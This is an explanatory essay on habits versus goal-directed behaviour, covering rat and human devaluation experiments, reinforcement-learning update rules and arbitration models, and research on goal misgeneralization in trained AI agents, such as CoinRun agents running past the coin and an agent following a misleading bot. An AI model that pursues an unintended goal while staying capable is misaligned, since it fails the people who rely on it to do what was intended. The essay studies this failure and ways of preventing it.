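When an animal keeps working for food that an experimenter has tried to make unappealing, its behaviour may be a habit, or it may still want the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found an example in rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Eight rats received an injection that caused nausea immediately after a single session with sugar water. Another eight received it six hours later, a delay that had not reduced sugar's appeal in earlier experiments. When tested the next day without sugar water (in extinction), the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much.

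An experimenter who had measured only the first action could easily have called it a habit. But in a second experiment, all the rats had the injection straight after training, and half then tasted the sugar water again before the test. The rats that had tasted it again performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat may need to taste the food and find it disgusting before its new dislike can affect an action far from the food. Robert Rescorla had found that rats could reduce their actions without this extra taste, but his rats reached the food directly, without having to push open a panel first.

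In people, the problem arose when two research groups, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, repeated Tricomi's snack task. Like de Wit and colleagues, they found that three days of training had no more effect than one. They then sorted participants by how much each had cut back on pressing for the devalued snack. Most people in both training conditions had hardly cut back at all. The researchers concluded that one day had been enough to form habits, so more training had no further effect.

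Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these participants still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it during the test, and they might have wanted it for later or thought that collecting more would count as doing well. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or in a hurry. In any of these cases, continuing to press was a sensible way to get something they wanted.

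To test this, they replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 students pressed keys when abstract images appeared, and earned pictures of diamonds or gold bars worth equal amounts. One group of 55 completed two blocks of training on one day, and the other 52 completed 12 blocks over three days. Rewards became available about every ten seconds, an interval schedule that should favour habits. Before analysing the results, the researchers excluded another 16 students who had failed to learn which image went with which reward.

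After training, the students learned from a message that one of the two rewards would now reduce their money. They rated how pleasant each reward was on a scale from −5 to 5, then returned to the task for a short extinction test with three trials for each image. Both training groups pressed far less for the reward that now cost them money, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.166).

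The researchers also scored how well each person had adapted by taking the change in their pressing rate for the reward that had kept its value and subtracting the change for the devalued one. Someone whose rate fell from 100 to 95 for diamonds and from 100 to 20 for gold would score −5 − (−80) = 75, whereas someone acting purely from habit would score about zero. The team had predicted that everyone would form a single goal-directed group, but the analysis split the students into 71 who adapted strongly and 36 who adapted less. Most of the 36 still scored above zero.

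After three days of training, 77% of the students adapted strongly, compared with 56% after one day. If habits had caused the weaker adaptation in the rest, it should have been at least as common in the three-day group. The students who adapted less also rated the devalued reward as more pleasant than the others did, so some had probably misunderstood the message. Across all students, those whose ratings of the two rewards differed more also changed their pressing more (a correlation of 0.32).

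Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalyzed the data from the two snack experiments. There too, people whose liking for the devalued snack fell less relative to the other snack tended to change their pressing less. The correlations were 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The change in hunger was not related to pressing in either dataset. The researchers also found a flaw in the scoring method. In their own experiment, some people never pressed for the devalued reward during the test but still counted as insensitive, because they had pressed so little in training that their rate could hardly fall.

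These results make it hard to accept that most people in the snack experiments had formed habits in a day. But the correlations are weak, so liking explains only a small part of why some people persisted, and the team had not planned these analyses. The experiment also had no group that used snacks, so the change from food to money may explain some of the difference from earlier results. And a threatened loss gives people a strong reason to override any habit they have. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge, the self-paced test can't show whether the training formed habits that the students then suppressed.

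### Are habits driven by goals?

Some psychologists think that apparent habits always serve a goal. In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) argue that habitual behaviour responds to the value of a goal and the chance of achieving it, but slowly, because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. When a behaviour continues long after its original goal has gone, they think it probably now serves a different one.

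Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, discuss one of Kruglanski and Szumowska's examples, a professor who walks to his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for renovation. If habitual behaviour is goal-driven, he must still have a goal of using the old door that briefly overrides his goal of using the new one. They argue instead that the familiar walk across campus simply triggers the route. Their main objection, a problem De Houwer had already acknowledged, is that however many hidden goals a researcher rules out, a defender of the goal-driven account can always suggest another.

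Wood, Mazar and Neal also point to experiments that tested directly for hidden goals. In one, hungry people who had practised choosing carrots kept choosing them when they could have had M&Ms, regardless of their implicit attitudes to either food. In another, a task's correct answers changed several times without warning. People whom the experimenters had subtly prompted to think about achievement adapted, while the others stuck with answers that had worked before. They conclude that even unconscious goals make behaviour flexible, whereas habits make it rigid. A habit can still serve a goal without depending on it. Fastening a seat belt from habit makes a driver safer, even if she isn't thinking about safety when she does it.

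De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that Wood, Mazar and Neal dismiss goal-based explanations too easily. Wood, Mazar and Neal had also reanalysed data from De Houwer's group on action slips, which are mistakes like the professor's, and found separate effects of habits and goals. De Houwer and colleagues call this reanalysis misleading and say that a finer-grained one supports a goal-based explanation.

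The objection that the goal theory can't be refuted holds against the claim that every habit serves some goal, but not against claims about a particular goal. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues proposed that people kept pressing because they still wanted the snack, which would have been refuted if liking the snack had been unrelated to pressing. The carrot experiment ruled out one explanation in the same way, but the participants may have had a goal that nobody measured, such as doing what the experimenters seemed to want.

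Hardwick's experiment is harder to explain by a hidden goal. People gave the old response when they had to hurry, and the correct one when they had slightly longer. According to Nebe and colleagues, people seem unable to overrule a habit in less than about 600 milliseconds. A learned connection between the stimulus and the response is a simpler explanation than a hidden goal, which would require that people want to give the old response for only about half a second and that practice strengthens this brief desire.

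## How can reward produce behaviour that ignores its outcome?

If practice connects a stimulus to a response, several rules for how the connection grows could leave a rat pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants. The rat might store a number for how much reward pressing has brought, repeat whatever it has done most often, or run a string of actions as one unit. Developers of AI agents often use policy gradients, a training method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it.

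### Storing the value of an action

In a common version of model-free control, the agent keeps a number Q for each action in each situation, which estimates the reward to come. After each action, it corrects the number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that followed the action. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error added to the old estimate, Q.

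Suppose Q for pressing a lever starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each press produces a pellet worth 1 to the rat. The first press raises Q to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After 50 presses, Q is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 0.995. An experimenter then feeds the rat pellets away from the lever and makes it ill, so that a pellet is now worth −1. The rat hasn't pressed the lever in the meantime, so there has been no prediction error for pressing, and Q is still 0.995.

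A model-based agent predicts the outcome of each action. It has learned that pressing produces a pellet, so it multiplies the probability of a pellet (1) by the pellet's current value (−1). This gives pressing a value of −1 before the agent has pressed again.

In an extinction test, each press brings a reward of 0, so the stored value, Q, falls to about 0.35 after ten presses, whether or not the rat's pellets have been spoiled. If presses deliver the spoiled pellets instead, Q falls to 0.795 after one press, 0.060 after six and −0.046 after seven. If doing nothing has a value of 0, the rat should then prefer it to pressing. This fits the finding that even extensively trained rats soon stop when pressing delivers food they don't want.

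The rat may have learned that the pellets are nasty, but it can't use this to correct the stored value, Q. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that a stored value is a total with no record of its parts. If a corridor leads to food worth 3 and water worth 2, the rat stores 5 for entering the corridor. When the food spoils, the rat can't tell from the 5 how much to subtract.

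The correction is even slower when an action leads to reward only through a later action. The rule then replaces r with the immediate reward plus the stored value of the situation the action leads to. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, model a rat that must press a lever and then go to a food tray. Suppose both actions have a stored value of 0.995. The first spoiled pellet lowers the value of going to the tray to 0.795 but doesn't change the value of pressing, because the situation that followed the press still had a high stored value at the time. The second pellet lowers the value of pressing only to 0.975.

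### Repeating an action regardless of its value

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, object that a stimulus should trigger a habit directly, without any comparison of expected rewards. Their model relies on repetition instead, and a simple rule of this kind gives each action in a situation a habit strength H, which changes as follows:

H ← H + α(1 − H) for the action taken

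H ← H − αH for every other action

Neither line includes reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 presses again bring habit strength to 0.995, and spoiling the pellets again doesn't change it. But when presses deliver the spoiled pellets, habit strength keeps rising, to 0.998 after seven more presses. Repetition alone would never make the rat stop, so the model also needs a goal-directed system to start the rat pressing and to regain control when the pellets turn out to be bad.

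Miller and colleagues show that their model reproduces insensitivity to outcome devaluation and contingency degradation, as well as the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. It also explains why animals and people in choice experiments tend to repeat their last choice more than its results justify.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found support for value-free repetition in seven datasets from 594 people. In six of the datasets, people learned by trial and error which of three responses was correct for each image in a block of two to six images. People can hold the answers for two images in working memory but struggle with six, so the larger blocks should reveal any slower kind of learning.

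Each image had two wrong responses. Someone who stores values should lower the value of a wrong response each time it fails, so their next mistake should tend to be the wrong response they have tried less often. People did this when a block had few images. Five datasets included blocks of six images. In those blocks, people in four of the datasets seemed to ignore how often each wrong response had failed. Late in learning, people in two datasets even tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

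Models that combined working memory with stored values could not reproduce this pattern, even when the stored values ignored failures. The best model combined working memory with a slow process that treated a wrong choice as if it had been rewarded. This is the same as setting r to 1 in the stored-value rule after every choice, which turns it into the repetition rule. Collins got the same result in the seventh dataset, where 34 people did a version of the task with unreliable feedback.

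The slow process can't learn a good policy by itself. In simulations of a choice between two options, it performed no better than chance. When working memory was added, it steered the simulated agent towards the better option, and repetition then made that choice more likely. Together, the two processes produced behaviour much like learning from stored values, so a learning curve that fits the stored-value rule is weak evidence that a person stores values.

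These tasks were short, gave immediate feedback and never devalued an outcome after training, so they don't show that overtrained rats lack stored values. Another human experiment suggests that the size of a reward can matter even when people don't average rewards gradually. Participants chose repeatedly among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that the latest reward for an option replaced its previous value, as if the learning rate were 1. Under that rule, a single spoiled pellet in the lever example would lower the value of pressing from 0.995 to −1.

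### Running several actions as one unit

*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) argues that habits form when actions join into units, as when someone types a familiar password without choosing each key separately. Early in training, a goal-directed process evaluates the consequences of each action. After enough practice, it selects between whole sequences, and each sequence runs to its end without further planning.

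In a simple version, the planner keeps an estimate P of how likely a sequence is to end in a certain result, and updates it after each run:

P ← P + α(o − P)

Here o is 1 if the sequence ended in that result and 0 if it didn't. When the planner next chooses, it multiplies P by the result's current value. Spoiling the final result therefore changes the choice at once, as in any model-based calculation. But the planner doesn't evaluate events in the middle of the sequence, so spoiling one of them doesn't affect its choice.

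An animal that relies on stored values should ignore devaluation wherever the outcome occurs, whereas one that relies on action sequences should ignore it only when the outcome falls inside a sequence. The sequence theory can therefore explain a rat that keeps pressing for a spoiled pellet only if the pellet falls inside a longer routine, such as pressing, eating and returning to the lever.

Sequences also explain some mistakes that stored values don't. Dezfouli and colleagues cite a monkey that learned to press a series of buttons for a reward and kept pressing to the last button even when the reward arrived partway through. An agent that looks up stored values makes a new choice at every step, so it has no particular reason to finish the series.

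In one experiment, 15 people each made 270 pairs of choices. Each option in the first choice usually led to its own slot machine, but about 30% of the time it led to the other one. People then chose between the machine's two arms, whose chances of paying varied during the session. Knowing which arm was better on one machine didn't help predict which was better on the other. Yet when people repeated their first choice after a win, they also tended to repeat the arm, even if they had landed on the other machine. They didn't tend to repeat the arm when they changed their first choice, so they hadn't simply come to prefer it.

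The same people also changed their first choices as the value of the machines changed, so they were planning as well as running sequences. Experiments designed to separate sequences from stored values have found evidence of both in people. Dezfouli and colleagues also report that habitual behaviour can become goal-directed again if an extinction test lasts long enough, and suggest that the sequences break up into single actions.

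### Making rewarded actions more likely

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After an action, the training program computes which changes to the agent's weights would make that action more likely in that situation. It then scales those changes by the reward, so a negative reward makes the action less likely.

Consider a policy with a single weight θ that sets the probability p of pressing, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After a press, the rule is:

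θ ← θ + α × r × (1 − p)

If θ starts at 0, the agent presses half the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 presses that each earn a reward of 1 raise the probability to about 0.82. Doing nothing earns 0, so θ stays the same when the agent doesn't press. Spoiling the pellets without delivering any leaves the probability at 0.82, because the training program changes θ only when a press earns a reward.

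| Rule | After 50 presses for good pellets | Pellets spoiled, none delivered | Presses deliver spoiled pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | Value of 0.995 | Still 0.995 | Below 0 after 7 presses |
| Repetition | Strength of 0.995 | Still 0.995 | Rises towards 1 |
| Policy gradient | Probability of 0.82 | Still 0.82 | Back to 0.5 after about 50 presses |
| Model-based calculation | Value of 1 | −1 at once | Stays at −1 |

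The difference between 7 presses and 50 comes only from the learning rates. Neither the stored value nor the policy changes until a bad result follows the press itself. If every reward were 1, the policy gradient would strengthen whatever the agent did, much like the repetition rule.

### How control could pass from planning to habit

None of these rules alone explains the classic finding that long training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation. In the example, the stored value is 0.41 after five presses and 0.995 after 50. Spoiling the pellets changes neither number, so a rat that used only stored values would be insensitive from the start, while one that used only model-based calculation would always be sensitive. To become less sensitive with training, a rat needs both kinds of control and a way to combine or choose between them, which researchers call arbitration.

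Daw and colleagues propose that the animal relies on whichever system is more certain. In their model, each system keeps a probability distribution over the true value of an action instead of a single estimate. The variance of this distribution measures the system's uncertainty. The animal uses the value from planning if planning has the smaller variance for that action, and the stored value otherwise.

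Early in training, planning gives more certain values because it makes better use of limited experience. Once a rat learns that the tray contains food, planning can use this immediately to value the lever press, while stored values are updated one step at a time, back from the tray to the lever. But the model assumes that each step of planning adds some error. After long training, the stored value of pressing becomes more certain because it requires no such calculation.

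This also explains why practice affects some actions more than others. Going to the food tray is only one step from the food, so in the simulations planning still controlled it after long training. Planning also kept control when the simulated rat had two actions that each earned a different food, because the rat had less experience of each action. Experiments with real rats had found the same pattern, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence about the tray less persuasive.

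Daw and colleagues' model offers a new explanation for why the rats had to taste the spoiled sugar water again before they performed the first of two actions less often. They suggest that the goal-directed system already has an estimate of the new value, and that tasting makes this estimate certain enough for the system to take control. If so, rats with brain damage that disables their stored values should not need the extra taste.

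Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, base the choice between habit and planning on time instead. They assume that planning gives accurate values but takes time in which the animal could be earning rewards. The lost reward is the planning time multiplied by the average reward rate. The benefit of planning is the expected improvement from learning an action's true value, which is zero if the animal would make the same choice anyway. The animal plans only when this benefit exceeds the lost reward.

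Suppose planning takes half a second and a rat gets an average of 0.2 units of reward a second, so planning forgoes 0.1 units. Early in training, the rat's stored values are 0.6 for pressing and 0.5 for resting, but the true value of pressing is equally likely to be 1.0 or 0.2. Planning changes the rat's choice only if the true value is 0.2, in which case the rat rests instead and gains 0.3 units. The expected benefit is 0.15 units, more than the 0.1 forgone, so planning is worthwhile. After long training, the stored value of pressing might be 0.995, with almost no chance that the true value is below 0.5. The expected benefit of planning is then close to zero, so the rat presses without planning.

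The rat computes this benefit only from its stored values, and spoiling the pellets doesn't change those values. So it can learn that the pellets are nasty and still not use that knowledge when it sees the lever. Keramati and colleagues recognise a similar limitation in people. Telling someone new facts can make their planning more accurate without making the model any more likely to use planning.

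The time-based rule also predicts that practice shortens decisions. Rats in a maze often pause at a junction and look from one path to the other before choosing, but do this less after long training. When two actions have equal stored values, a small correction could change which is better, so planning remains useful and the rat stays sensitive to devaluation.

In both models, planning controls behaviour at first and habits take over later. This is the opposite of the order seen in the rats described earlier, which became sensitive to devaluation only after longer training. At best, the models explain what happens in some tasks.

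In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) criticise arbitration because it requires an extra controller in the brain, and they think there is still too little evidence for one. They also point out that Daw and colleagues' model implies that planned and habitual choices take equally long, while Keramati and colleagues' model implies unrealistically sudden switches between slow and fast choices.

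In their alternative, preferences for different actions build up over time until one reaches a threshold. Frequent repetition makes the preference for an action start closer to the threshold, while the animal's goals determine how fast each preference grows. A strong habit can therefore determine the choice before the goals have had much influence. Simulations of this model reproduced the main devaluation results without an arbitrator. So explaining the effect of training amount requires some way of combining habits and goals, but not necessarily a separate process that picks between them.

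### Training without a model does not make an agent habitual

Psychologists use "model-free" to describe how an animal chooses, but AI developers often use it to describe how a training program changes an agent. In the models of animals, the term describes both learning and choice, since the animal learns by updating a stored value and chooses by looking up that same value. A neural network trained by a model-free method may still plan when it chooses.

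Developers often keep an agent's weights fixed after deployment, so the update rules no longer apply. If its policy were the single weight θ, the agent would keep pressing with a probability of 0.82 however many spoiled pellets it received. It would be less flexible than an overtrained rat, which stops when the pellets are bad. But most policies compute the probability of each action from what the agent observes, which may include information about outcomes.

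Suppose that a lamp beside the lever is green when the pellets are good and red when they are spoiled, and that training includes both colours. Pressing earns 1 under the green lamp and −1 under the red one. A policy gradient will teach the agent to press only when the lamp is green. The developer then freezes the weights and stops calculating rewards. When the lamp turns red, the agent stops pressing at once, although training never gave it a model of what pressing does.

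Stored values could produce the same behaviour if the agent kept separate values for pressing under each colour. Whether stored values respond to devaluation therefore depends on which situations the agent distinguishes. In *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, Pauli et al. describe a model in which an animal's internal needs affect how it interprets its situation. A hungry rat and a full one could then have different stored values for pressing the same lever.

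The agent with the lamp might still only have two habits, one for each colour. A harder task could show whether it has learned more than that. Suppose there are five levers and five foods, and in each episode a screen shows which lever produces which food and which one food is good. There are 120 ways to pair the levers with the foods and five possible good foods, making 600 situations. The developer trains the agent on 300 of them and tests it, with fixed weights, on the rest. If the agent had only learned a separate response to each training situation, it would have no learned response to the test situations. To choose the right lever almost every time, it would have to be combining information about what each lever does with information about which food is good.

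A policy gradient could produce either kind of agent. It makes successful presses more likely, but it doesn't determine how the network computes which lever to press. Some networks seem to learn to plan when trained this way. The software agent described earlier is in a similar position when a user tells it that the old tests are obsolete. The agent receives no reward and its weights don't change, but the message is part of the text it observes and can affect everything it does next. Whether the message has the right effect depends on what the network learned in training.

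We also can't reliably infer that an agent that plans during training will change its behaviour when an outcome loses its value, because it may store the results of its planning and keep acting on them.

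## When an AI agent pursues the wrong goal, is that a habit?

A trained agent can fail in unfamiliar surroundings because it has lost its skill, or because it uses its skill for the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that stayed competent but went to the wrong place. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent outside its training distribution still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. This looks a little like a habit, because the agent keeps doing what used to bring reward. But a habit doesn't depend on the value of its outcome, whereas the agent may be seeking a different outcome.

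### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the images an agent received from a video game, the agent could no longer play properly. They call this a capability failure because the agent didn't do anything else well.

To separate the two kinds of failure formally, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was pursuing some goal, or it was following an arbitrary rule that turns each observation into an action. If the agent's score is low but a goal explains the path better, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. They tried this on artificial paths across a grid. For paths that led efficiently to the target's former location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that they came from an agent pursuing a goal. For paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route, then followed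 it to the end, the probability was only 0.07. The memorised route resembles Tolman's strip-map, and is closer to the popular idea of a habit than goal misgeneralization is.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a broader definition that covers any learning system. The system's behaviour in the new setting must fit some unintended goal, and the system must also be capable of the intended task there, at least after a little extra training. It doesn't have to represent a goal internally or desire one.

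Neither definition includes the psychologists' belief and desire criteria. An agent can therefore misgeneralize its goal under either definition and still be acting from habit, so we have to look at what each agent did to tell whether it was.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level.

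They then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. During training, going to the coin and going right had required the same actions and earned the same reward.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory. They found that agents trained with the coin only in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it anywhere.

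An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so both teams also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin at the end scored almost the same whether they could see it or not. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

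### When the policy and the value estimate disagree

Langosco and colleagues used a training method with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to determine which actions to strengthen. When the trained agent plays, the actor chooses actions without using the critic's estimates.

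To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to have learned that being next to the wall was valuable.

The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so if the actor had been seeking what the critic valued, it should have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The developers had rewarded reaching the coin, but the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall and the actor moved right.

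Anyone who used the critic to find out what the agent was pursuing would have got the wrong answer. The result also shows that the actor wasn't simply choosing whatever had the highest stored value, as the model-free animals in the earlier calculations do. It fits better with a tendency to move right that no longer depends on any estimate of value. But the actor's network might contain its own estimate of value that differs from the critic's.

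The CoinRun agent kept going in its usual direction and ran past the coin, like the rats that made their usual turn in the plus-shaped maze. This behavior doesn't show whether the agent or the rats were pursuing a goal.

### Why moving the coin does not devalue it

*Predictive representations* (2024) notes that the early devaluation studies in effect changed only the rewards. In the CoinRun test, Langosco and colleagues left the rewards alone, so the coin gave a reward of 10 wherever it was. They instead separated two features that had always occurred together, the coin and the right-hand end of the level. This tests which feature controls the agent's behaviour.

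To devalue the coin, an experimenter would let the agent learn that coins are now bad, then test whether it still goes for them. The CoinRun agent can't learn this, because its weights are fixed and its network has no memory and takes only the current picture as input. A developer could train it with good coins in one colour and bad coins in another, like the green and red lamps in the earlier example, but that training would produce a different agent.

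Even with a suitable agent, devaluing the coin would be the wrong test if the agent is seeking the right-hand end. The agent would keep running right, and an observer might call this a habit, as happened with the players in De Houwer's fruit task. To test whether running right is a habit, an experimenter would have to devalue the right-hand end itself, which neither team did.

The agent's skill in new levels doesn't settle whether its behavior is a habit either. It could get through most of a CoinRun level with a few reactions, such as running right and jumping when an obstacle or enemy is close. None of these reactions requires the agent to represent the end of the level.

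A related experiment gives better evidence of a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agents ignored it and still found their way to the corner. A rule such as "go up or right" would often lead to a dead end, so reaching the corner reliably suggests that the agents used the corner's location to choose a route.

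Agents can also have fairly consistent preferences among objects they never encountered in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) scored how strongly each of their maze agents favoured various objects. These scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of new pairings. This consistency is hard to explain as a general loss of competence, but it could still reflect habit, if the sight of some objects triggers approach more strongly than the sight of others.

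### Keys and shields that are no longer useful

Two other experiments come closer to outcome devaluation because something that had been useful to the agent stopped being useful.

In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, but only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying.

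An agent that wanted keys only for opening chests should have stopped collecting them once it had enough. Perhaps the agents had come to value keys for their own sake, or perhaps seeing a key made them approach it automatically. The second explanation fits well with their chasing the pictures of keys, though an agent that valued keys might also have mistaken the pictures for real ones.

In Shah and colleagues' game, an agent gained 1 point for each apple it collected and lost 1 each time a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but an agent carrying one would destroy the next monster it met. Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then had no use for shields. They still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

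These agents could see the whole grid, including that the monsters had gone, but they had hardly ever been in that situation during training. To recognise that shields were now worthless, they would have needed to have learned that shields were useful only against monsters. A rat in a devaluation experiment has an easier task, because it has fallen ill after eating the food.

Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced situations without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. Longer episodes made the agents more sensitive to the outcome because the episodes included situations in which shields were useless. In the textbook account of animals, long training makes behavior less sensitive to the outcome.

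### Following a bad guide

The agent in Shah and colleagues' best-known example received signs that it was doing badly, which the CoinRun agent never did during a level. It comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), and its developers wanted it to learn by watching others. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles, and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gets a reward of 1 for each sphere it visits in the right order and −1 for each wrong one. The first sphere always gives a reward of 1, and the agent may go round the correct cycle in either direction, so with five spheres a random order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

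The agent often trained alongside a scripted bot that knew the correct order. The bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it, remember the route and continue alone. It could do this in worlds it had never seen.

Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent could still find its way around obstacles, but it followed the bot and repeatedly lost points, scoring far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure.

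The agent received its past reward as one of its observations, so the information that something was wrong was available to it. To react, it would have needed three things:

1. An input that showed it was losing points. It had this.
2. A memory that could connect the losses to the order in which it was visiting the spheres. It had a memory, which it used to repeat routes after its partner left.
3. Training in which following a partner sometimes lost points and trying another order did better. The expert bots always knew the correct order, so the agent had little opportunity to learn this.

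A reward given as an observation is just another number to the network, with no built-in tendency to make the agent stop what it is doing. Training may even have taught the agent the wrong response to a loss. If it mostly lost points when it strayed from the expert's route, the best response in training would have been to follow the expert more closely. The agent's developers proposed training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to copy.

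The agent following the bad guide also kept going because its weights were fixed, so it could not learn while it acted. It continued in conditions that would soon stop even a rat with a strong habit. Shah and colleagues describe another agent that did keep learning, in a world where it earned rewards by chopping down trees. It chopped so many that few grew back, and its rewards fell almost to zero for a long time, but it eventually learned to leave enough trees standing.

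But the agent followed the bot over new ground and changed course when the bot did, so its behaviour was not a fixed response. An agent whose goal was to stay with its partner would do the same. Losing points would devalue that goal only if the agent cared about points. The agent may have had the wrong goal or a habit of following, and its persistence while losing points doesn't show which.

### Failing at an easier game

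Some agents fail in a way that fits rigid responding better than pursuit of a wrong goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) took agents trained on old Atari games, some by the team and some by others, and tested them on versions that should have been easier. In one game, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the easier version the cars don't move. In another, the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, and in the easier version the blocks are lined up and still.

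To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers had more than 120 people each practice one of 15 games for up to 15 minutes, then tested them on the original and changed versions. People did better on the changed version of 13 games, slightly worse on one, and clearly worse on a maze game with a new layout. The agents mostly did much worse on the changed versions. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games.

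In the table tennis video game Pong, an agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the paddle moves up and down with the ball. Earlier research had found that agents do this. Blüml and colleagues made the paddle stay still while the ball approached the agent, which removed the cue that agents relied on but left the ball as visible as before.

An agent that aims to cross the road and can work out how its moves will get it there should find stationary cars easy, but one that relies on familiar traffic patterns might fail. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it wouldn't be succeeding at something else, so we wouldn't need another goal to explain its failure.

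These experiments don't show that the agents were insensitive to an outcome's value, because points were worth as much in the easier games. They show that the agents' responses depended on particular cues, as habits do, but a goal-directed agent could also fail if the changed picture confused it. Some failures may also involve a wrong goal. In a game where a kangaroo has to rescue her child, Blüml and colleagues found that agents put fighting enemies first, so removing the enemies may have removed what the agents were pursuing.

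The results also varied between agents. IMPALA still scored higher on average than expert human players on the changed games, and agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels were generally less affected. Each agent had trained on a single game, mostly with methods from 2015 to 2018, so the findings are weak evidence about systems with broader training.

### What causes an agent to learn the wrong goal?

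If strengthening rewarded actions inevitably produced a wrong goal, changing which levels an agent trains on should not prevent it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a way of choosing levels where pursuing a wrong goal earns less reward, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while one that always finds the cheese averages 1. Training that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible could produce either mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when levels that distinguish it from the right goal are rare enough.

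Regret is the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score on that level. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce it. If the mouse goes to the corner, the adversary will choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1. A mouse whose worst regret is at most 0.01 must therefore go for the cheese almost every time. The researchers prove that such an agent can't misgeneralize by more than this margin, whatever mix of the available levels it later meets.

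In practice, the adversary is imperfect. The researchers tested three games with cheese, dishes, keys and chests. In two of them, ordinary training reliably produced the intended behaviour only when about 10% of levels exposed the difference. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, where ordinary training failed. But these methods also failed when such levels were too rare for the adversary to find. In the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret from the best score seen so far, and high scores were hard to reach by chance.

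Both kinds of training used the same type of network, rewards and rule for updating weights. Using different levels was enough to change what many of the agents pursued. Gaps in the training levels therefore seem to be a main cause, since ordinary training seldom penalised the wrong goal. Repetition, which psychologists often blame for habits, looks less important here. In one game, much longer ordinary training slightly improved the agents' behaviour.

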